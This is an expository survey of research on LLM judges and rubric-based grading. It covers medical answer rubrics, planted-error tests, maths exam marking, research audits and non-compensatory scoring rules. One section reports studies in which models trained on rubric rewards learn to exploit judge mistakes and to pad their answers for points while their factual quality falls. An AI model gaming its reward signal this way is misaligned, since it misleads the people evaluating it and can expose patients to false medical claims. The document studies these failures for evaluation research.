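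The other four showed a clear difference. Using the whole rubric lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to general questions, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on chatbot replies. But on essays by learners of English, it raised Luna's accuracy from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%. Only the essay gains remained significant in the main analysis after correction for the number of comparisons. Separate calls cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek.

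Halo could have produced the essay gains, so they may not count against scoring each criterion separately. With the whole rubric, Luna's accuracy fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion, where it had been relatively good, but rose from 13% to 31% on syntax, from 12% to 26% on vocabulary and from 8% to 19% on phraseology. One would expect this if seeing all the criteria together pulled the scores towards one another. Luna had been scoring the essays more than a full level too low on average, so a pull towards its less severe scores would bring the harsher ones closer to the human labels. If the human scores contain halo too, a judge with more halo might also agree with them more often.

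Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo, so this is only a possibility. A tester could check it by damaging only the syntax in copies of the essays and seeing whether the other scores fall further when the judge has the whole rubric.

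## Medical answers: errors that the rubric never asks about

Scoring each criterion separately doesn't reveal an error that no criterion covers. Developers often grade a chatbot's answer to a medical question against criteria that doctors wrote for that question. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors occur in these answers.

Their main benchmark is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has about 5,000 conversations about health and rubrics by 262 doctors. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things that an answer should not contain. An LLM judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is

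$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total points of all criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{total points of all positive criteria}}.$$

Suppose an adult asks what to take for a headache. One answer recommends 1 g of paracetamol, and a copy of it recommends 10 g. An invented rubric might grade them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer with 1 g | Answer with 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable over-the-counter painkiller | 5 | Met | Met |
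| Suggests rest and fluids | 3 | Met | Met |
| Says to see a doctor if the headache is sudden or severe | 7 | Met | Met |
| Recommends antibiotics | −6 | Not met | Not met |

The change turns a normal dose into a dangerous overdose, but both answers get 15 out of 15 points. The judge may well be able to detect that 10 g is too much, but no criterion clearly calls for a deduction. A criterion such as "States that an adult can take up to 1 g at a time" would catch the error, but doctors who write a rubric in advance can't foresee every number an answer might get wrong.

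### Planting errors without using the rubric

Farrow and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model answer 500 HealthBench questions, along with questions from two other benchmarks. HealthBench Professional contains tasks from clinicians' own work, and LiveMedBench draws on real cases from the internet. The researchers then planted errors of 13 types, using the paired method described above for chatbot answers. Each damaged copy went through four steps:

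1. Two models independently decided whether an error of a given type could occur in the answer. The researchers went ahead only if both agreed.
2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made a small edit that introduced the error, without reference to the rubric.
3. A program checked the size of the edit. For a wrong dose, for example, the edit could replace no more than six tokens (words or parts of words).
4. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked that the copy contained exactly one error of the intended type, that the error could affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read naturally.

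If an edit failed a check, the system tried once more and then gave up.

Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. According to the published figures, both reviewers judged that it could for 76 pairs, and both judged that it could not for only five.

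The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs, which is about what chance would produce if each answered yes 80% of the time. The reviews are therefore good evidence that most of the planted errors matter, but weaker evidence about which ones do. Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or a wrong threshold (such as a blood pressure target) answered yes, but reviewers disagreed about invented evidence. One damaged answer about hair transplants cited a non-existent study of 15,000 cases to support a correct figure. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

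### Mostly ties

The researchers scored the original and the damaged copy separately with each benchmark's own rubric. They counted a win if the original scored higher, a loss if the damaged copy did, and a tie if the scores were equal. They summarised the results with a measure called paired AUROC:

$$\text{paired AUROC} = \text{share of wins} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of ties}.$$

With 30% wins, 60% ties and 10% losses, it is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A perfect evaluator would reach 1, and one that could not distinguish the two versions would get 0.5. But an evaluator with 60% wins, 40% losses and no ties would also get 0.60. That evaluator would be reacting to almost every pair, often in the wrong direction, whereas the one with 60% ties would not be reacting to most errors at all. The three shares are therefore more informative than the summary:

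| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. In nearly every tie, the judge gave both versions the same verdict on every criterion. An error has fewer chances to change a verdict on HealthBench Professional, which has only about two criteria per question, than on HealthBench, which has more than eleven.

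Some of the wins are also due to chance. When the same judge, GPT-4.1, graded the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% changed between win, tie and loss. If such noise favours each version equally often, subtracting losses from wins gives a rough estimate of how often the error itself lowered the score. This estimate is about 20% on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional.

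### Which errors the criteria cover

To find out why some errors were easier to detect, Farrow and colleagues had three language models label whether each question-specific HealthBench criterion concerned the content the error had changed. The last column of this table gives the share of damaged answers for which no such criterion existed, by majority vote of the models. It covers 1,602 of the 1,921 damaged answers. The table leaves out failure to seek information, which had only six pairs.

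| Planted error | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged copy scored higher | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent problem treated as not urgent | 55 | 73% | 24% | 4% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 233 | 61% | 34% | 6% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 44 | 57% | 39% | 5% | 47% |
| Minor problem treated as urgent | 103 | 47% | 42% | 12% | 47% |
| Missing step or safeguard | 226 | 34% | 56% | 11% | 35% |
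| Wrong diagnosis | 118 | 31% | 56% | 13% | 41% |
| Conclusion applied too broadly | 211 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 146 | 20% | 69% | 12% | 72% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 42 | 19% | 67% | 14% | 80% |
| Invented evidence | 436 | 19% | 66% | 16% | 95% |
| Unjustified certainty | 73 | 18% | 73% | 10% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold | 228 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 88% |

The original won most of the pairs for only three error types. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can easily foresee that a good answer should recommend urgent care, but would find it much harder to foresee which study an answer might invent. Every reviewer considered wrong doses and thresholds serious, yet these were among the errors that the scores reflected least often.

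Missing steps fit the pattern less well. Most of these errors had a relevant criterion, but the original scored higher in only a third of the pairs. Even a relevant criterion often missed the error. Across all error types, the paired AUROC for a single relevant criterion was 0.609, so it favoured the original only about 22 percentage points more often than the damaged copy. One reason may be that the researchers defined relevance broadly. For a wrong dose, a criterion only had to refer to the drug, so "Recommends paracetamol" would count as relevant even though an answer that recommends an overdose would meet it. The rubrics may therefore have covered a smaller share of the errors than the table suggests.

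More criteria of the same kind would probably not help. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties, but their paired AUROC was no higher. The extra verdicts often broke ties in favour of the damaged copy.

Newer judges did somewhat better. Farrow and colleagues had three models grade another set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had planted the errors:

| Judge | Original scored higher | Same score | Damaged copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
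|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 60% | 9% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 52% | 9% | 0.656 |
| GLM 5.2 | 41% | 42% | 17% | 0.619 |

GLM 5.2 had more wins than GPT-4.1 but also nearly twice as many losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better than GPT-4.1 at detecting unsupported extra diagnoses, with a paired AUROC of 0.78 against 0.51. But all three judges had AUROCs close to 0.54 on wrong thresholds. A more knowledgeable judge can evidently make up for some gaps in a rubric, but not all.

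### What specific facts contribute

A separate experiment varied the rubric while keeping the errors the same. It used MedHallu, a collection of medical questions that each have one correct and one false answer. The collection labels a false answer as hard if it fooled most or all of a panel of strong models. Farrow and colleagues tried three kinds of rubric:

- the same 12 general criteria for every question, such as being medically accurate and complete;
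- criteria by OpenRubrics, a model that writes fairly general principles for each question;
- criteria by RubricHub, a system that writes about 29 criteria per question, most of them about specific facts.

These are the paired AUROCs on the 195 hard pairs:

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B as judge | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same criteria for every question | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
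| RubricHub | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

With the general rubric, the result depended heavily on the judge's medical knowledge. Qwen3-14B scored the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse. The gap between the judges nearly closed with RubricHub, whose criteria state specific facts, because a judge without the relevant knowledge can still check whether a text contains a given fact.

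The researchers then removed all the criteria that checked specific facts, which made up 79% of the RubricHub criteria for the hard pairs. GPT-4.1's paired AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, ties rose from 3.6% to 39%, and wins fell from 77% to 47%. Ties may have risen partly because far fewer criteria were left. Removing the same number at random would show how much this contributed. But a comparison of individual criteria also supports the researchers' explanation. Among criteria that at least one answer in a pair met, those about specific facts were about twice as likely as the others to distinguish the correct answer from the false one.

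On MedHallu, RubricHub also had an advantage that rubric writers lack in most real uses. The correct answers came from the conclusions of research abstracts, and RubricHub had access to the rest of each abstract when it wrote the criteria. A small model that only checked whether each answer agreed with that text did almost as well as the rubrics.

### Naming the error in the rubric

One possible remedy is to add the error types to the rubric. Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each of the 13 types, such as citing a fictional study, and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6% of the planted cases and flagged 1.1% of the matching originals.

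The originals were a poor control for this apparently excellent result because they lacked the added citation. The researchers replaced the invented studies in 40 damaged answers with real ones they had verified by hand. GPT-4.1 still labeled the evidence fabricated in 29 of 30 answers citing studies from after 2024, and in eight of ten citing studies from before 2024. One of its explanations labeled a study fictional because "2026 is in the future". It flagged real studies about as often as invented ones, so it was apparently reacting to the presence of a specific citation. Qwen 2.5 32B made a similar mistake in the RFC test when it flagged old documents that were still current.

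The criteria for other error types caught fewer errors: 62% of wrong treatments, 31% of wrong doses, 17% of wrong thresholds and 2% of missing steps. A criterion that forbids wrong doses doesn't give the judge the right dose. By contrast, the criterion for failing to seek information flagged too many answers, about 45% of all the originals.

### Checking claims by search

Searching for evidence can supply facts that a rubric lacks. Farrow and colleagues tested a simplified version of SAFE, a fact-checking method from Google DeepMind, on 380 HealthBench pairs in which the original answer and the damaged copy had received the same rubric score. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, wrote a Google search for each one, and decided whether the results supported it. The researchers left out the two error types that involve omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to check.

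The system extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the damaged answers, and judged 87.5% of those claims unsupported. It therefore flagged about 78% of the errors that the rubric scores did not reflect (0.887 × 0.875 ≈ 0.78). For wrong doses, the figure was 83%.

But the system also flagged claims as unsupported in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had checked that these answers were free of errors, so some of the flags may be correct. If all of them were false alarms, the system's $d'$, the measure of separation used earlier for chatbot answers, would be only about 0.6. For wrong thresholds, the system flagged 61% of the errors and 53% of the originals, so search helped little in detecting this type of error.

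The 55.3% is also hard to interpret because the paper describes it in two ways. The main text refers to claims from original answers in general, but the appendix refers to the same check run on the original version of the altered claim. If the appendix is right, the system rejected more than half of the ordinary claims it checked. An answer contains about 32 claims on average, so if the system rejected the others at the same rate, a typical answer would receive about 18 warnings.

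Farrow and colleagues suggest searching medical sources instead of the open web. They tried to extend the test to MedScore, a fact-checking method that can use a medical library. But MedScore split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

### Training a model on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A gap in the rubric then affects what the model learns to write as well as how people measure its answers.

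Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. They compared the training judge's verdicts with those of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the training judge was the weak GPT-4o-mini, the medical model increasingly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in training, all three stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

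About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several requirements, and the training judge gave credit after accepting only some of them. Criteria with several requirements may be common. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for combining requirements, although this detection rate depended strongly on the judge used. The judge also flagged 65.4% of the criteria as misaligned or rigid.

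Even with the stronger training judge, better rubric scores did not mean better answers. The three outside judges preferred the trained medical model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but they preferred the untrained model on 78% when they did not. Without the rubric, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities:

| Quality | Medical test questions: before training | After | HealthBench: before training | After |
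|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On HealthBench, the model's rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while its ratings for factual correctness and overall quality fell. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics reward. In the training rubrics they analysed, about 90% of the weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, and 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. On HealthBench, where the decline was smaller, the shares were 76% and 23%.

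The instructions for judging without the rubric may have exaggerated the overall decline, because they told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. As the trained model's answers met more of the criteria for including content, the number of false claims rose, but the share of claims that were false did not. The answers to the medical test questions had nearly tripled in length, so there was more room for mistakes. The extra false claims are still a problem, because a patient might act on any of them.

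*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar decline to the way rubrics add up points. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Even a harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point. As expected with compensatory scoring, an answer could leave out the key advice and more than make up the loss by mentioning something else.

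They then trained Qwen3-4B on such rewards. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the general criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. HealthBench's doctors had agreed on these general criteria, and the researchers had kept them out of training. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both general criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

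Shortening the answers by 42% did not restore the lost score. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. An answer then earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. The researchers' full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. This raised the score to 36.8 on the general criteria and 35.0 on the question-specific criteria. The model still did much worse on the general criteria than before training, and deleting the key recommendation still lowered an answer's score by only 2.2 points under the new reward.

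A language model, not a doctor, graded the answers on both sets of criteria. Judges also disagree more on the general criteria. In Farrow and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 88% of question-specific criteria but only 71% of general ones. But two judges also found a decline when they compared the medical answers without any rubric. One preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

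Another approach is to check facts during training. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model of the same name, reports that the developers' previous model, once it met the common criteria, tended to add rarer clinical details to gain a few more points, which increased the risk of false claims. The developers therefore added a second check that splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for evidence. Because one round of training can produce thousands of claims, the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for claims with similar meanings, which cuts searches by about 85%. The paper acknowledges that the system can treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same, so it could approve a wrong dose because it had already approved the correct one. The developers added a further step to reduce such errors.

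## Student proofs and research audits: errors that are named but not deducted

A judge may find an error that the rubric covers and still barely lower the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-4 Turbo, whose explanations sometimes mentioned mistakes in answers that had lost no marks. The problem is easier to study in maths exams, because experts mark them step by step and a judge can explain each deduction.

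### Marking students' exams

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 224 solutions that high-school students wrote in exams in autumn 2025, with 16 solutions to each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and derivatives. Software transcribed the handwriting, and the researchers removed solutions in which transcription errors might affect the marks. Experts scored every step. When a second person marked 50 solutions, 82% of the scores matched exactly and none differed by two points or more.

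Four LLM judges then marked the solutions. They had a reference solution with the marks for each step and had to analyse the student's work before scoring it. For comparison, they also marked 224 solutions to the same problems by seven smaller language models, which the researchers had told to write like students. Experts had scored these too. A two-point difference from the expert score usually means the judge misjudged a substantial step in the reasoning.

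| Judge | Students: same score as expert | Students: two or more points off | Models: same score as expert | Models: two or more points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 26% | 58% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 29% | 68% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 41% | 52% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 49% | 37% | 43% |

All four judges did better on model-written solutions than on students' solutions, although DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both. Gemini's mean squared error was 2.96 on the students' solutions and 1.24 on the model-written ones, compared with 0.18 between the two human markers. Someone who tested Gemini only on model-written solutions would therefore expect less than half as many serious disagreements as it had on real exams.

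Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are more varied than models' mistakes and less familiar to language models. They measured the highest probability that a small model gave to any word or part of a word in the next step of a faulty passage. It averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. Longer steps tend to score higher on this measure, but a standard measure of predictability also rated the students' text as less predictable. Presentation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the grading errors. When the researchers rewrote 72 badly misjudged student solutions in a standard style, Gemini's scores were still at least two points off on 64 of them. However, rewriting would not correct transcription errors, and the models' solutions had none.

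One of Gemini's least accurate marks was for a trigonometry problem. Students had to simplify a function, find its value at 0, its period and where it increases, and then prove an inequality. One student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*, with 2 sin 2*x*. The expert gave the solution 2 points out of 14. Gemini called the substitution a "Major Error" but gave the solution 11 points.

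Gemini applied a common marking convention, which gives credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake. Some of that credit is defensible. For instance, both expressions are zero when *x* is 0, so the mistake did not affect the function's value there. But the student's proof was about the wrong function. Gemini identified this function's correct minimum as a coincidence but still gave partial credit. Under the expert's rubric, the mistake invalidated the later parts.

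In another case, a student had to show that a sequence was geometric, meaning that each term is the same multiple of the one before. The student checked only the first few terms and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini pointed out both faults but took off only one point for the missing proof. It gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

The researchers classified 64 solutions on which Gemini was at least two points off. In 26, the disagreement was mainly about how heavily to penalise a mistake. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation. These categories don't cleanly separate errors that Gemini missed from those it penalised too lightly. The geometric sequence, for example, counts as a gap in the logic, even though Gemini had described it.

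Changing the prompt did not help much. Telling Gemini to verify the solution before grading it raised the share of serious disagreements from 29% to 35%. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini stayed below 40% exact agreement even when the judges were shown two marked solutions to the same problem.

### Did the judge notice?

In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) planted errors in mathematical reasoning to test CoT-Pass@k, a metric that depends on an LLM judge. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem reaches the correct answer. CoT-Pass@k also requires the judge to approve the reasoning, or "chain of thought", so that lucky guesses don't count.

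The researchers took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They made four damaged copies of each by simple text replacement, giving five variants including the original. Each wrong number was close to the one it replaced. Three judges assessed every variant three times, and the majority decided. One of the judges, R1-distill, is the one the metric's developers used.

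| Variant | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle of the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| The correct answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

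Changing a number in the middle of a solution made no measurable difference to any judge. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong, so general leniency can't explain this result for them. They were more willing to accept a wrong answer when the same wrong number appeared throughout the reasoning. They seem to have relied heavily on whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed.

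When a judge accepted a solution with a consistently wrong final answer, it probably missed the error, since it would have had little reason to approve the solution if it had detected one. Small differences were especially hard to detect. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the correct one, but 26% when it was more than double the correct one.

Acceptance of solutions with a number altered partway through is harder to interpret. Later calculations still used the original number, so a judge might have noticed the wrong one and excused it as a typing error. The researchers also didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to the argument. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether a judge missed an error or excused it. Because the prompt asked judges to list issues before giving a verdict, a tester could sort the accepted solutions by whether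 that list mentions the planted error. More capable judges would help with errors missing from the list, but fixing the acceptance of listed errors requires changing how findings are turned into a verdict.

The judges did detect some flaws in reasoning. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the solutions with correct answers from an older generation of models, though nobody checked how many of those rejections were justified. It rejected only 5% of such solutions from newer models. With 64 attempts per problem, requiring the judge's approval lowered the older models' scores by an average of 19.7 points and the newer models' by 4.1. For current models, the metric meant to check reasoning therefore gives nearly the same result as one that checks only answers.

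### An audit that found the errors and passed the work

A research audit presents its findings and scores side by side. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) proposes publishing research as a structured package of claims, experiments, code and results, along with a record of failed approaches. An LLM auditor reads the package and lists its faults, each with a severity. It also scores six qualities from 1 to 5 and gives an overall grade based on their mean.

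The researchers planted five errors in each of 23 packages made from machine learning papers.

| Planted error | Found, of 23 |
|---|---|
| Claim that cites a non-existent experiment | 23 |
| Claim that recommends an approach recorded as a failure | 23 |
| Narrow result restated as a universal one | 23 |
| Claim without the required statement of what would disprove it | 21 |
| Experiment linked to a non-existent claim | 5 |

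The auditor works through the claims one by one, which probably explains why it missed most of the experiments that belonged to no claim. Liu and colleagues recommend using an ordinary program to check for such experiments.

The second row covers what the researchers call leaks, in which a rejected approach reappears in the claims. The auditor rated 22 of the 23 leaks as critical. Its instructions were to score the relevant quality 1 if the record of failed approaches contradicts the claims, and 2 if that record is only boilerplate. It scored that quality 3 or 4 in all 22 critical cases.

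The overall grade then hid even more. In 17 of the 23 audits, the auditor rounded the mean up just far enough to reach the acceptance line, although every package contained five planted errors. A score of 1 instead of 4 on one quality would have lowered the mean of the six scores by half a point. The grading rule also set a minimum score for each quality, but this can't stop a bad package if the auditor scores that quality too high.

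This is stronger evidence that the auditor's scores don't match its findings than that it detects errors accurately. A planted error counted as found if the auditor complained about the right claim or experiment, regardless of the reason or severity it gave. The published results also give no false-alarm rate for undamaged packages. But the scores of 3 and 4 contradict the auditor's critical findings, whether or not those findings were correct.

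### Changing the list of errors

If a judge bases its score on the errors it lists, changing the list should change the score. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested this with three older open models, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each judge marked error spans in a text, explained each error, rated its severity from 1 to 5, and then scored the text from 1 to 5. The researchers edited the list and had the judge score the text again from the edited list.

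The texts were short stories and two sets of news summaries. The table shows how often the score changed, as a range across the three judges.

| Change to the list | Stories | SummEval summaries | QAGS summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All severities raised by 2 | 22–57% | 28–68% | 21–60% |
| All severities raised by 2 and explanations rewritten to match | 26–75% | 61–79% | 36–59% |
| Two invented errors added | 8–27% | 30–50% | 24–45% |
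| One critical error added | 19–44% | 50–71% | 24–51% |

The added critical error covered the whole text, had the highest severity, and came with the explanation that it "completely compromises the quality of this text". The score stayed the same in 29% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge and the texts. Some changes had the opposite of the expected effect. Making every error one point milder lowered about 10% of Nemotron's top scores for factual accuracy on SummEval.

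Not all of these unchanged scores are faults. A text that already has the lowest score can't fall further, and a five-point scale leaves little room for small changes. The judge could also still read the text, so it may have ignored the added critical error because the text didn't contain it, and it could still see any error that had been deleted from the list. Raising the severity of errors that the judge had found is a fairer test, but the scores often stayed the same there too. The list is therefore an unreliable guide to why a judge gave a particular score.

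### Computing the verdict from the findings

Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having the model produce only the findings and a program compute the verdict from them. In their audit, a rule that rejected any package with a critical finding would have rejected at least 22 of the 23. Without a false-alarm rate, it is unknown how many sound packages the rule would also have rejected.

MQM already works this way for translations, and so does TIGERScore, an LLM-based metric that adds up the penalties for the errors it lists. Terentowicz and colleagues note that TIGERScore's score always follows from its findings but correlates less well with human ratings. The scoring rule may not be the cause, since the model may find the wrong errors or misjudge their severity, and a fixed rule carries those mistakes into the score.

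The scoring rule also affects whether a critical error leads to rejection. Suppose an auditor scores six qualities from 1 to 5 and accepts work with an average of at least 4. If a critical error lowers one quality to 1, the work can still pass when the other scores are high enough. A rule that caps the overall score at 2 whenever the auditor reports a critical error would reject it.

| Work | Auditor's report | Average | Total with cap |
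|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No errors | 5.0, accept | 5.0, accept |
| Critical error | Finds it | 4.3, accept | 2.0, reject |
| Critical error | Misses it | 5.0, accept | 5.0, accept |
| Sound | Reports a critical error by mistake | 4.3, accept | 2.0, reject |

The average masks the critical error, but it also protects sound work from a false alarm. The cap removes both effects, because the program receives the same report in the second and fourth rows. Neither rule helps if the auditor misses the error.

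Suppose 50 of 1,000 pieces of work contain a critical error, and the auditor finds 90% of these errors but wrongly flags 4% of the sound work. Averaging accepts all 1,000 pieces. The cap rejects 45 of the bad pieces and 38 of the sound ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the cap rejects 9 of them and about 40 sound ones. In that case, it is worth using only if accepting a bad piece does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a sound one.

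More checks make false alarms more likely. If each of the six qualities could trigger the cap, with an independent false-alarm rate of 4% each, about 22% of sound work would get a total of 2. A developer could send capped work to a human reviewer instead of rejecting it. With 50 bad pieces and an overall false-alarm rate of 4%, the reviewer would read 83 pieces instead of all 1,000.

### Giving the errors to the judge

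A softer approach leaves the score to the judge but first adds information about the errors to its prompt. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to machine-written reading-comprehension questions, which can be fluent but have no answer in the passage, or have a different answer from the intended one. A small classifier checks for ten error types. The system then gives the judge the detected types that are relevant to the quality being scored, with their descriptions.

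The table shows results with the larger of two classifiers. The correlations are averages over seven qualities on one benchmark. The accuracies come from another benchmark and are for deciding whether a question has an answer. All four judges are old.

| Judge | Correlation with people: judge alone | With ErrEval | Accuracy: judge alone | With ErrEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 0.32 | 62.9% | 67.5% |
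| Qwen3 8B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 74.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.35 | 84.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.37 | 0.41 | 78.5% | 80.4% |

The gains are consistent but mostly modest. TIGERScore's correlation on the same benchmark was only 0.15, but it uses a different model, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to its fixed rule.

The researchers also counted how often Llama 3 gave the top score of 3 to questions that people had rated 2 or lower. With the extra information, the share fell from 84% to 72% for whether the question can be answered from the passage, and from 94% to 81% for whether it fits its intended answer. Llama 3 still gave full marks to most of the bad questions. The classifier must have missed some of the errors in these questions, but Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may overlook the reported errors and keep their original opinion.

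Wrong findings could make the scores worse. On the development set, 17.5% of the classifier's error labels were wrong. GPT-4o would have been a much worse source, since 47.6% of its labels were wrong when it did the same task without training.

The evidence that wrong labels do harm is indirect. On a set of 300 questions, Llama 3's correlation with human ratings was 0.29 without any error information, 0.46 with labels from the best version of the classifier and 0.50 with labels from people. The correlation fell slightly when further training made the classifier worse. For relevance, adding the labels lowered some correlations by up to 0.02. These small losses may be due to wrong labels, the changed prompt or chance. A direct test would give the judge a false error label for a sound question and measure how far the score falls.

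Such a test would also expose a dilemma, because a judge that can ignore a false finding can also ignore a true one, while a judge bound by a fixed rule must count both.

### Limiting what the judge can overrule

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, studied judges that choose between several answers to the same question. They restricted when the judge's choice counts instead of trying to improve the judge. Their rule is non-compensatory, meaning a high score for one quality can't make up for a lack of evidence.

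One example is a question about the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup. An answer might say that Qatar hosted it, that Qatar's capital is Dubai, and that the answer is therefore Dubai. The capital is Doha, but a judge that gives one overall score may still rate the answer highly because the reasoning is fluent and the last step follows from the others.

For questions with source documents, the rule compares three answers: the majority answer $m$, the judge's favourite $s$, and a "repair" $r$, which a model works out separately. Let $c(a)$ be 1 if answer $a$ appears word for word in the documents and 0 if it does not. The system returns

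$$
\begin{cases}
r & \text{if } c(r)=1 \text{ and } c(m)=c(s)=0,\\
s & \text{if } c(s)=1 \text{ and } c(m)=0,\\
m & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

If most answers are "Doha" and the documents contain that word, the judge can't replace it with "Dubai", even if it rates the reasoning for "Dubai" higher. But the evidence check only looks for the answer's exact wording. If the documents mention Dubai for some other reason and never mention Doha, the rule accepts the judge's wrong answer. It also treats a correct paraphrase as unsupported.

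Arithmetic problems have no source documents, so the system solves the problem again and checks the result. It returns the new answer if it can extract one and the majority answer otherwise, without using the judge's preference.

The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged answers from an even smaller model. The last column shows the results of a separate test they ran after fixing the rule.

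| How the system chose the answer | GSM8K, 500 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | HotpotQA, 30 further questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| Majority answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8% | 15.7% | 10.0% |
| Non-compensatory rule | 58.2% | 17.3% | 26.7% |

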